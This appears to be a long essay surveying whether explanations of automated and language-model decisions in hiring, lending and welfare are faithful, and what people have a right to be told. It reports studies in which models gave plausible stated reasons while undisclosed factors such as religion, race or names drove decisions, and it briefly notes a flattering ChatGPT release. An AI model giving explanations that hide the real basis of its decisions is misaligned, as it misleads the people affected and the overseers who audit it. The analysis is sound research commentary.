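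Unlike tests that plant hints in exam questions, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted, in seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model proposed factors that might matter, and for each factor another wrote two versions of each application that differed in that factor. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted the decisions significantly and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

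One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its rejection described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only about 12% of the responses where the decision had changed. A rejected applicant who read the explanation about her debts would have had no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

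The method finds only factors that a model proposes, and the rewriting can accidentally change more than one thing. It also probably misses some cases, because it counts a factor as cited even when it is dismissed as irrelevant in the reasoning. Not everything it finds is unfair. Two models favoured loan applications in a formal tone, which a lender might be able to defend.

### Evidence that the explanations are informative

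Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests like Turpin's look for weaknesses that will disappear as models improve, and ignore what explanations do reveal. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will decide similar cases. For example, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

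(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models in the study scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than those that other models wrote for the same answers. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

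These results are compatible with the hiring experiments. If a name changes the decision for 4 applicants in 100, an explanation that discusses only qualifications can still predict the other 96 decisions correctly. It would do well on Mayne and colleagues' test while omitting what those 4 applicants most need to know, which is that their name changed the decision.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can, by chance, give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, which complicates all such tests. One changed decision therefore proves little. Researchers need many cases or repeated runs, but the applicant usually receives one explanation from one run.

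### What a false reason does to each purpose

A false reason does the most harm to someone who wants to contest a decision. The applicant might send the employer proof that she once led a team, and the model might then reject her again for a different stated reason. She would still have had no chance to contest the real one. In Europe, a company has to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and a model's own account is poor evidence of that procedure unless somebody has tested it.

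Someone who wants to do better next time may lose even more. The applicant could waste a year gaining management experience that never mattered to the decision.

Even a true reason can mislead an applicant if it is incomplete, as with the loan applicant's missed payments. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied cases in which fixed rules produced a refusal and a language model only had to explain it. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets of more than $100,000 and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to exclude them, but the model mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would refuse them because of the home.

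Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals with several possible grounds and checked whether changing the facts cited in each explanation could reverse the decision. It could for 92% to 99% of explanations from the most advanced models, but for only 23% to 70% from the smallest. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the most advanced models averaged 84%. Asking a model to list every rule that caused the refusal helped most of the weaker ones, and giving three of them the complete list of reasons raised their average to 95%. When a decision follows fixed rules, an agency can therefore work out the reasons from the rules and use the language model only for the wording, but an employer whose language model makes the decision has no complete list of reasons to give it.

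The model's explanation matters much less if an independent reviewer can decide the case on its merits, as a recruiter can by comparing the CV with the job description. But a review only helps applicants who ask for one, and a convincing rejection letter gives them less reason to ask.

Investigators have to look past the stated reasons to expose discrimination, as they did with credit and welfare decisions. This is at least easier with language models, because an employer can submit the same CV to a model under two names thousands of times, whereas a human recruiter would soon notice. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* notes that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023.

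A false reason also undermines accountability because it misleads Herbert about his own decision. His employer can still answer for the result, but neither of them will know what to correct. Officials who use a language model could defend a published rule while the model applied a different one, so citizens would judge the wrong policy.

A doctor deciding when to rely on a model is in a better position than the applicant because she sees many cases. Explanations that are usually informative may improve her decisions overall, provided she has other ways to catch the misleading ones. The applicant has only one case, and if her explanation is misleading, it helps her little that most other people received accurate reasons.

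In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) fear that fluent explanations will mainly benefit the organisations that issue them. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to enable people to challenge it, to respect them as autonomous agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They think machine explanations serve only the last purpose well. For example, having to write down her reasons makes a judge take more care, but it does not have this effect on a machine.

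The claim about care may be too strong for language models. Karvonen and Marks found that three models showed a racial bias of 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable bias when they had to reason first. Requiring reasons can therefore change a model's decisions, though not because the model is protecting its reputation. But the bias returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

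### What developers want to understand

Developers and safety researchers also want explanations of language models, mainly to find faults before release. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until it performs well, and because engineers don't write the model's rules, nobody knows in advance everything it will have learned. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for studying these numbers in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In a passage that Reece (2025) quotes, he writes that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and compares the aim of the research to an accurate MRI scan of a model.

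Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, compares finding faults in a model to debugging ordinary software in its post *on optimism for interpretability*. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, its expert testers had noticed that something felt "off". Goodfire wants tools that trace such behaviour to particular parts of the model and its training data, so that engineers know what to repair.

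The rejected applicant and the developer need quite different things:

| | Rejected applicant | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Someone with no technical training and no access to the model | Engineers and researchers who can inspect and alter the model |
| Object | One decision and the rule behind it | The model's behaviour, including in situations nobody has tried |
| Test of success | She can find a mistake or get a better decision | They can predict a fault, find its cause and remove it |

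Current tools fall well short of Amodei's aim. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions people can read. In one of their examples, variable names misled the model Gemma about the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether changes like this one would alter a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone.

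The tools usually detected both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but rarely connected the two. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had clearly helped researchers find odd behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. Such behaviours may be easier to find because they leave traces unrelated to the conversation. The new test covers only causes that anyone could find by editing the prompt, but developers need the tools most when no such check exists. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for the harder ones.

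Developers can sometimes repair a fault without a full explanation. In the hiring study, Karvonen and Marks found patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender in four models and neutralised them. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, while scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by up to 3.7 points. This repair would help future applicants without giving them any explanation, but an applicant the model had already rejected would still need the employer to reconsider her application.

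## How philosophers have sorted the reasons

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to classify requests for explanation, such as the developer's and the rejected applicant's. Some classify them by who is asking, others by what needs explaining or what the explanation should achieve. Classifying requests by who is asking separates the developer from the applicant, but may group together two applicants who want different things.

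### Explicability as an ethical principle

In 2018, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a principle of "explicability" for AI. They added it to four principles already used in medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and act justly. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) describes its two parts as intelligibility, which concerns how a system works, and accountability, which concerns who is responsible for the way it works.

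Asking both questions is useful because Uber's drivers could understand the minimum rating even if nobody were accountable for blocking their accounts. However, the principle doesn't specify which decisions need an explanation.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the principle of explicability wrongly ties the duty to explain to whoever or whatever makes a decision, when it should depend on the decision itself. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance, and he thinks it would be odd to require all children to be "explicable". Similarly, a bank should give reasons for refusing a loan whether an employee or an algorithm made the decision, but nobody needs a reason for a computer's move in the board game Go. He argues that once people have worked out which decisions need explaining, the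 principle is no longer about AI.

Robbins also describes software that locks a credit card when a payment looks fraudulent. He thinks it does not need to explain its decisions, because the customer can confirm the payment. Uber's software also flagged suspected fraud, but a driver could not unlock his account by confirming that his trips were genuine. The comparison supports Robbins, since the two systems do similar work and differ mainly in how they affect people.

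His other example is less convincing. Emergency operators use software that monitors calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for the operators, and is on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that the software can't cause harm, because the operator would have missed the same cases without it. But operators who expect the software to detect a cardiac arrest might listen less carefully, as Dell'Acqua suspected recruiters did when they had an accurate system. Robbins does accept that it would be very hard to establish that a system carries no risk.

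Cheon keeps a duty of explicability that is specific to AI but limits it to morally significant uses. Developers share this duty because only they can directly make a system explicable, and they have to do so long before it is used for decisions such as whether to refuse someone a loan. Cheon calls it a prima facie duty, meaning that stronger reasons can override it. In medical diagnosis, for example, greater accuracy might justify using a system that nobody can explain. In practice, this is fairly close to Robbins's position.

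Robbins also describes a catch-22. A judge can use an explanation to check a risk score only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if people know that, he argues, programmers can write those considerations into ordinary rules and don't need machine learning. However, knowing which considerations are acceptable does not seem to be enough to write the rules. A judge can reject a score that relies on skin colour without knowing how much each earlier arrest should count. Likewise, a lender may know that income and missed payments are acceptable considerations and use machine learning only to find their weights. The argument is stronger for reading X-rays, where nobody can list in advance every pattern that might matter.

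The two philosophers disagree more clearly about who should receive the explanation. For Robbins, its purpose is "meaningful human control", meaning that a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the system's decision, so he concludes that it should go to the loan officer. An applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income can't judge whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. Cheon replies that an explanation can be necessary for the applicant without being sufficient. The applicant might also notice that the bank has counted a debt she has already repaid. Robbins grants in a footnote that applicants may need explanations for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake.

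Cheon concludes that decision-makers need explanations to decide autonomously, and that decision-subjects need them so that their trust is warranted. But he assumes that people can't make sure a system is fair without an explanation of how it works. Amsterdam found bias in its welfare model by comparing results across groups, which doesn't require such an explanation.

### Acting on a decision and evaluating it

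Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, sort proposals for explanation by the benefit people expect from it. Some people value explanations in themselves, some because they enable people to act, and some because they reveal the basis of a decision so that others can evaluate it. For example, an American lender's refusal letter may help an applicant act, but it gives her little help in judging whether the lender's rule is fair.

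Their main contribution is the argument that once people know what a rule is, they usually evaluate it by intuition. If a lender counts missed payments, most people can think of a reason why it should, so the rule seems acceptable. But companies often value machine learning because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition is a poor guide to those.

A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, imagines a decision that considers the colour of people's socks. Many people would find this unreasonable even if it had a rational basis. The post suggests that their complaint may really be about the world, because they can't understand why sock colour should predict anything. It distinguishes this from a complaint of injustice, in which people fully understand the algorithm and want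 someone to justify it.

More detail about the model would not help with either complaint, so Selbst and Barocas also want companies to explain how they developed it. For instance, a lender could state why it chose to predict missed payments in the first year, where its data came from and which alternatives it rejected. A critic could then argue that the first year is a bad measure of whether someone will repay a 20-year mortgage, without having to judge the model's use of data about socks.

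However, their category of evaluation is broad. A regulator looking for discrimination, a citizen judging a welfare policy and a driver looking for the person responsible are all evaluating something, but they need different information. Babic and Cohen (2024) draw one useful distinction within this category. They want explanations to guide people's actions and plans, to reveal the actual reasons for a decision and to support moral and legal judgements, and they argue that current methods often can't do any of these. Revealing the actual reasons should be a separate category, because even a careful moral judgement is unreliable if it is based on a false reason.

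### Krishnan's three problems

The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people usually want to understand an algorithm for the sake of something else. By demanding an interpretable algorithm, they mistake one possible solution for the problem. Buijsman sets out the three problems she considers and her answer to each:

- **Justification:** a decision-maker needs a good reason to believe a system's output. Krishnan answers that it is enough for the system to be sufficiently reliable.
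- **Discrimination:** people need to detect and prevent unfair treatment. She answers that they can look at how results are distributed across groups and correct biases with techniques that don't require an explanation.
- **Reconciliation:** a person has to combine her own judgement with the system's. Krishnan suggests that she only needs to know which features the system considered.

Her answer on discrimination is the strongest, as the welfare and hiring cases showed. But comparing results requires data on many people, which a single rejected applicant doesn't have.

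Her answer on justification works until someone questions a particular result. Robbins gives the example of the world's best heart surgeon, who leaves a sponge inside a patient. If a nurse asked why, nobody would reply that leaving it there must have been right because the surgeon is so good. A system's record of reliability is a reason to believe its output when we know nothing else about the case, but it isn't enough to dismiss evidence that this output is wrong.

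The answer on reconciliation is the weakest. The dermatologist already knows that the system used the photograph, but not whether its output depended on the mole. Buijsman doubts that knowing which features the system used would help, because feature attributions did little to improve people's decisions in experiments. But this is also a problem for supporters of explanation, because many current explanations are feature attributions. Independent diagnoses might reconcile the two judgements better than either approach.

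Krishnan also warns that a causal explanation may not justify a decision. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing her paper, quotes her comparison with someone who is asked the reason for an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. She does not want to abandon the concept of interpretability entirely, but recommends discussing its aims directly where possible. Her three problems do not cover all of those aims, because they mostly concern whether a decision is correct and fair and leave out the applicant who accepts a refusal and wants to know what to change.

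### Who is asking and what needs explaining

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort the reasons for explainability by who has them. They found more than 100 publications that presented explainable AI as indispensable to some aim, and collected nearly 30 aims from them. They assigned these aims to five groups: the people who make decisions with a system, its developers, the people it affects, the organisations that deploy it, and regulators. For example, they assigned debugging to developers, and fairness to affected people and regulators.

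Most of the publications behind this list asserted that explanations would serve the aim in question without providing evidence. Langer and colleagues want researchers to check whether an explanation improves understanding and whether that understanding then achieves the aim. An explanation can fail at either step. An applicant may misunderstand a chart of the features that influenced the decision, or understand it and find nothing in it she can use.

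But someone's role doesn't determine what she wants from an explanation. Among affected people, CK, who was refused a phone contract in Austria, wanted to check her score, while a refused borrower may only want to know how to qualify next year. Langer and colleagues list accountability as an aim of regulators, but Uber's drivers wanted it too. The organisations that sued over SyRI don't clearly fit into any of the five groups. Langer and colleagues say they may have missed some groups because they relied mainly on work from computer science.

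Yao instead sorts explanations by what people could change with their help. Some explanations concern the mechanism and others its social setting, and either sort can cover one output or the model's general behaviour. This gives four kinds:

| | Mechanism | Social setting |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Diagnostic: exposes the inner workings that produced it | Explication: makes it understandable to someone |
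| General behaviour | Expectation: identifies stable patterns in what the model does | Role: justifies using the model in its social context |

Each kind of explanation has its own test. A diagnostic explanation should help an engineer find a fault, and an explication should help its recipient understand. Sarah Bax, the Washington teacher who asked how anyone could justify the ratings, wanted a role explanation.

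A justification of a single decision is harder to classify. A teacher may accept that a district can use test scores and still ask why it dismissed her after a year in which half her class changed schools. A role explanation justifies the model in general, and an explication could make her score understandable without defending the dismissal.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes six types of explanation in its 2020 guidance, written with the Alan Turing Institute: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data it used, how the organisation tried to make it fair, how safely and accurately the system performs, and what impact it may have. Organisations can provide several of these even if the model is opaque, and a person who learns who is responsible at least knows whom to contact. However, only the rationale directly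 explains why a decision came out as it did. Most of the others are closer to transparency, so an organisation could write pages about its system without answering the applicant's main question.

### Purposes in law and business

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues divide the field by what reasons do in law: improve decisions, help people challenge them, show respect and strengthen authority.

Several of these effects depend on the person who gives the reason. A judge normally cites a rule that is broader than the case in front of her. If she says that a tenant can keep his flat because the landlord gave too little notice, she will find it hard to rule against the next tenant with the same complaint. Reasons can also matter when nobody can appeal. Someone who loses in a supreme court can still criticise its reasoning in public, and the court shows him more respect by giving him reasons he can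 challenge.

The other classifications mostly overlook these effects on the decision-maker. But Wasserman Rozen and colleagues assume that a machine has replaced the person. A loan officer who has to write and sign the reasons for each refusal may still take more care and feel bound by the reasons she gave before, even if software advised her. Their objections apply best to companies that let software both decide and write the refusal letter.

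In *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of purpose for explaining AI. A developer may have a functional purpose, such as debugging a system. A scientist may have an epistemic purpose, such as learning about a disease from a model that predicts it. A company that wants satisfied customers has an economic purpose, while governments and citizens have ethical, political and legal purposes.

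The distinction between economic and ethical purposes is useful because companies can easily present one as the other. A bank that tests its refusal letters by asking customers how satisfied they are is pursuing an economic purpose, even if it calls the project "responsible AI". For the people subject to decisions, though, the typology is rather coarse. It puts contesting a decision, exposing discrimination and holding someone to account in a single category of ethical, political and legal purposes, and these are the demands that people most often confuse.

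### Aims that depend on other aims

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) classifies each aim by its target, its function and its justification. The target may be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or an institution. The function may be to provide knowledge, guide action, protect people, affect their state of mind or support a moral or legal judgement. The justification is technical if the aim rests on something measurable, instrumental if the aim is a means to something else, and normative if the aim rests on an ethical commitment. The paper adds a "meta-normative" category for reasons that regulate other requirements, for example by settling conflicts between them.

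Fairness illustrates all three. Its target is mainly the AI system, so a company can't make an unfair model fair by explaining it better. Its function is to protect people from discrimination. Its justification is partly meta-normative, because someone has to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness, as Amsterdam did.

The paper also treats trust and accountability as higher-level aims that depend on more basic properties, such as faithfulness, being met first. If an auditor uses an explanation to certify that a hiring system ignores race, the certificate is unreliable unless the explanation matches what the system actually does. Researchers can draw these dependencies as a diagram, look for the steps that no existing method can perform, and work on those.

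This is probably the most useful scheme for someone planning research, but the order of dependence does not always hold outside research. The Dutch data protection authority held Uber to account without first obtaining a faithful explanation of its fraud software, because establishing that no employee had reviewed the decisions was enough. The classification is also somewhat less informative for an aim that fits everywhere, such as fairness, which the paper's overview links to all 14 categories on the three axes, though more strongly to some than to others. The paper acknowledges that its judgements are interpretive, that other experts might draw different diagrams, and that nobody has yet validated the scheme on a large scale.

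### Whether an explanation is good in itself

Most of these classifications treat explanations as a means to something else. Alpsancar and colleagues defend this view explicitly, pointing out that explanations are not always useful, appropriate or wanted. Nathan Colaner accepts that explanations serve other aims but argues that they are also intrinsically valuable, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He gives three arguments, based on participation, knowledge and what he calls actualisation.

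This dispute differs from the one between outcome-based and procedural reasons. Vredenburgh argues from self-advocacy and Lazar from legitimacy, which are both procedural reasons, but both philosophers value explanations for what they make possible.

We can test Colaner's view by imagining that the woman whose tumour a screening system missed asks what happened, even though she can do nothing with an explanation and has no wish to sue or to help other patients. If the hospital made up a convincing story, it might relieve her as much as the truth would, but the hospital would have wronged her. She therefore seems to want knowledge, not just comfort.

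An instrumentalist can reply that the true explanation is still a means, because it helps her make sense of her own life or shows that the hospital respects her. The dispute is hard to settle, since any benefit of knowing can be described as a further aim. But Colaner's view alone would not show how much effort a hospital should put into finding the explanation. Few people would want an explanation of every email that a spam filter removes, so even if explanations have some value in themselves, the case for a demanding duty to explain has to depend on what is at stake.

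The people in the cases all wanted explanations for some further purpose, so they did not need to settle whether explanations are also good in themselves. If they are, that strengthens these demands but does not change what would satisfy them.

### The aims compared

Each classification covers part of what we need to know about a demand, so the table below combines them and applies them to the cases. Its last column follows Krishnan's advice to look for other ways to achieve the same aim.

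| Aim | Who asks | What needs explaining | Kind of explanation | Test of success | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | CK, Houston's teachers, Loomis | One decision, including the data and calculation | Causal and case-level, or normative if they dispute the rule | They can find a mistake and get someone to correct it | A new decision by someone who has not seen the score |
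| Get a better decision next time | A refused borrower | How the rule applies to her | Counterfactual, with changes she can realistically make | She makes the change and gets the loan | A calculator that lets her try out different figures |
| Expose discrimination | Rejected applicants, journalists, regulators | The pattern of decisions across groups | Causal and system-level, then normative if the groups fare differently | They can detect unequal treatment and judge whether it is justified | Comparing results, or changing only the name on an application |
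| Hold someone to account | Uber's drivers, the Dutch authority | Who made which choices | Causal, covering people as well as software | An identifiable person or body answers and can face consequences | Records of approvals, and a named reviewer with real authority |
| See whether public power is justified | The organisations that challenged SyRI | The policy and the rules the system applies | Mainly normative and system-level | Citizens can judge and dispute the reasons | Inspection by an independent body if the rules must stay secret |
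| Know when to rely on a system | A dermatologist | The output for one patient | Causal and case-level | She follows good advice and rejects bad advice | Independent diagnoses, a biopsy, figures on accuracy |
| Find and repair faults | Developers of a language model | The model's behaviour, including in new situations | Causal and system-level | They can predict a fault and remove it | Extensive testing and retraining |

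The last column lists an alternative to explanation for every aim, but the person asking often can't arrange it. A borrower can't build the lender's calculator, and a rejected applicant can't compare 10,000 other applications. Either of them can ask for an explanation without help, which may be one reason people ask for explanations even where an alternative would work better.

The causal and normative entries are also hard to merge. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, trust, contestability and planning all depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on its "justifiability", meaning its ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. This is attractive for contesting a decision, because if a lender has to show that a refusal was correct and can't, the borrower should win without having to find the fault herself.

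A justification for a decision may not help someone plan if it leaves out what determined the decision. A lender might justify refusing a loan by citing the borrower's low income, although its model rejected her because she had recently changed jobs. Her income might be a good reason to refuse her, but if she changes jobs again to earn more, the model will reject her again. To plan, she needs to know what the model responds to, whether or not it is the best reason for refusing her.

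### Two conflicts between aims

One explanation sometimes can't serve two aims at once. The sharpest conflict is between an organisation's wish for people to accept its decisions and their ability to challenge them. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of errors in its data, and tries two letters, each on a similar group of 1,000:

| | Reassuring letter | Specific letter |
|---|---|---|
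| What it tells people | The bank considered their application carefully, but it did not meet the criteria for responsible lending | The income, debts and missed payments that the bank counted against them |
| People who complain | 10 | 120 |
| Wrongly refused people who complain | 2 | 40 |

The reassuring letter leaves 48 of the 50 mistakes uncorrected, while the specific letter leaves only 10. Yet if the bank counts complaints, the reassuring letter looks 12 times as good. These figures are invented, but the worry they illustrate has some support. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a review of hundreds of publications that found growing interest in explanations that increase trust or persuade people, but little or no growth in research on explanations that show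 how a system works.

The bank benefits when people it has wrongly refused don't object, so it can't resolve this conflict by writing more clearly. Someone else has to set the test. A regulator, for example, could check how many known errors people find after reading the letter.

The second conflict can arise even if the lender wants to help. Advice on how to get a better decision next time assumes that the lender's data are correct, but someone contesting a decision may need to question those data. The loan applicant with a recorded income of $30,000, for example, scored 15 when she needed 20. The lender could truthfully tell her that five more years in her job would have been enough.

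Now suppose she really earns $40,000 and a clerk typed the wrong figure. With the correct income, she would have scored 20 and received the loan. The advice to stay in her job is still a correct counterfactual explanation of the lender's calculation, and it sounds helpful, so she may wait five years for a loan she already qualifies for. If the letter also stated the income the lender had used, she could spot the mistake right away.

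## Whether people have a general right to an explanation

A borrower whose bank recorded the wrong income could benefit from an explanation without having a right to one. A right imposes a duty on someone else, and explaining decisions can be expensive. In *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, Munch and Bjerring (2025) report a consensus that people have a moral right to an explanation when automated systems make high-stakes decisions about them, but warn that the cost creates a problem for this right. The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right.

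The law can't settle whether people have a general moral right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the EU gives people a legal right to have some decisions explained and India does not. People in both places could still have the same moral right.

### Three versions of the right

Karlan and Kugelberg concentrate on the versions of the right that they consider most plausible and popular:

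- a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision
- a right based on public reason, the idea that those who hold power must justify it by principles that citizens with different values could accept
- a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decision-making.

Critics of a general right to an explanation conclude that it is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what matters. The earlier cases help test these objections.

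Another right can already entitle people to an explanation of a decision, which can make a separate right to one look superfluous. Houston's teachers could sue without relying on a separate right, because due process already required the district to give them enough detail to show an error. The objection therefore only concerns which right entitled the teachers to an explanation, not whether the district owed them one.

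An employer whose language model rejects an applicant may be unable to discover the real reason, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But the employer chose to use this model. If a restaurant throws away the labels on its ingredients, it can't tell a customer with a nut allergy what is in the sauce, but she can fairly complain that it should have kept them. The employer has a better excuse if no explainable method would do the job nearly as well.

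The objection that other means work better than explanation is most convincing for whole systems. Amsterdam found the bias in its welfare model by comparing groups, although staff could already see how the model calculated each score. A government that must justify a fraud policy to citizens with different values can defend the policy's aims and costs, and describing the software might add little. Lazar would still want citizens to be able to check that officials follow their own rules.

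Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar areas of social and natural science policy. For example, a government may base its vaccination schedule on a model that hardly any citizen could follow, yet few people claim a personal right to have the model explained. One possible reason is that a vaccination schedule applies to everyone and its critics can debate it in public, whereas a welfare refusal applies to one claimant, who may be the only person with both the motive and the knowledge to object. But this would justify treating individual decisions differently from general policies, whether a human or a machine makes them.

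Some critics of a general right to an explanation concede that sometimes only an explanation can secure an important good, for instance when nothing else would reveal an unjustified decision about an individual. They consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Rarity alone seems a weak objection, since a right to appeal against a conviction would be worth having even if courts seldom convicted innocent people. A welfare office also can't limit its explanations to the mistaken refusals that nothing else would reveal, because it doesn't know which ones those are.

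Rarer mistakes do cost more to find, however. If each explanation costs £5 and one in every 2,000 refusals contains a mistake that only an explanation would reveal, the office pays £10,000 for each mistake it finds. That might be too much when the decision is about a bus pass, but not when it is about someone's only income.

### Taylor's proposal to judge outcomes

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that people have good reasons to want explanations, such as checking whether a decision was fair, protecting their autonomy or finding out whether a system harms society. She doubts that automated systems can supply what these purposes require.

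Taylor's argument starts from "difference makers", factors without which a decision would have been different. A bank might tell a rejected mortgage applicant that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. This could help her next time, but to judge whether the rule is fair, she needs to know why loan history matters. It may show how responsibly people use credit, or it may only be correlated with affluence, in which case the rule could entrench existing inequality. Taylor concludes that people sometimes need a "reason explanation", which gives the decision-maker's motivation and justification for counting a factor.

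People may be unable to identify reliably which factors made a difference to a complex system's decision, and it is unclear whether a system can have reasons at all. Taylor compares asking a system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her. Even if these explanations were available, a right to them would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries faced. She doesn't think this burden rules out a right, but it makes one harder to justify.

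The worry about difference makers seems less serious for simple decisions such as loans, because counterfactual explanations can often identify the difference makers. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that these explanations also require little computation.

Taylor accepts that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, but notes that companies typically keep these secret too. A legislator could require the bank to disclose why it lets the model use loan history. The bank may only be able to say that loan history improves its predictions, which would not tell the applicant whether it does so by picking out affluent people. Her problem would then be that the bank doesn't understand its own rule, and she could reasonably ask it to find out why the rule works.

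Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist judicial policies, people can object without knowing why it does so. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. She also draws on London's argument about medicine.

This approach suits the discrimination cases, in which people learned more from group figures than from individual reasons. It helps a single applicant less, because she can't learn from figures for thousands of borrowers whether the bank was right about her or what she could change. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve each purpose, and that someone would still have to show how it protects individual autonomy.

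### Whether people hold machines to a double standard

Taylor's comparison with bank managers raises the question of whether people and machines are held to the same standard. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often expect more transparency from machines than human decision-makers can provide. A loan officer may decide largely on how much he likes an applicant in the first few seconds, then sincerely give a more respectable reason. Even a careful official normally gives only a few sentences about the factor that mattered most to her, not a full account of her thinking.

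Zerilli and colleagues criticised a House of Lords committee that wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. They feared that this would keep new systems out of the fields that had most to gain from them. But they still supported a modest right to an explanation, which would entitle people to the kind of reasons people give one another in everyday life, not to a description of a system's inner workings.

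One problem with this standard is that a language model can meet it with an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision. If people accept an official's rationalisations, it may seem unfair to reject the model's. One answer is that people should not accept the official's so easily either, especially if nobody can question her. Another is that the reasons she gives, unlike the model's, may bind her in later cases.

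Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh take the opposite view and argue, according to Taylor, that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. One reason to agree is that a faulty model can refuse similar people at every branch, while a prejudiced loan officer harms the customers he meets. Another is that investigators can test a model far more thoroughly than a person, as the experiments with altered CVs showed. Both reasons justify stricter testing, but neither shows that each applicant should receive a fuller explanation than an official would have given her.

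Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen (2022) hold that the same right applies to human and automated decisions. They describe an overworked doctor who tells a patient by phone that he needs heart surgery, without explaining anything. This seems no better than a computer doing the same. They also deny that important decisions are ever purely automated, because people choose the data, set the thresholds and decide to use the system. Those people can be asked for their reasons even if the software has none.

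In their view, the right protects "deliberative agency", the ability to form judgements and carry out plans for one's own reasons. People have a right to an explanation if two conditions hold:

- They lack knowledge that matters to their important beliefs or goals. Not knowing that a roundabout is closed may make someone late, but it is too trivial to count.
- Another person or institution has that knowledge or is responsible for providing it.

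A technical description may not satisfy this right. A patient who asks why he needs surgery wants to know the reasons for having it, and a list of the steps a computer performed would not help him decide whether to agree.

Jongepier and Keymolen compare withholding such knowledge with lying, because in both cases one person manages another instead of letting him act on his own reasons. The comparison is strongest when a company invents a reason. A patient given no reason knows that something is missing and can seek a second opinion, but one given a false reason may not think to do so.

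Their account also changes the significance of Taylor's worry about bank managers. If important refusals require reasons no matter who makes them, bank managers should always have given reasons. The right Vredenburgh describes in *The Right to Explanation* also covers opaque institutions that don't use algorithms.

### What decision-makers might owe people instead

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) focus on how institutions decide rather than on what people learn. They argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, which involves duties about how to form beliefs and how to act on them. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and this counts heavily against opaque systems. The problems they discuss include inaccuracy, ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence.

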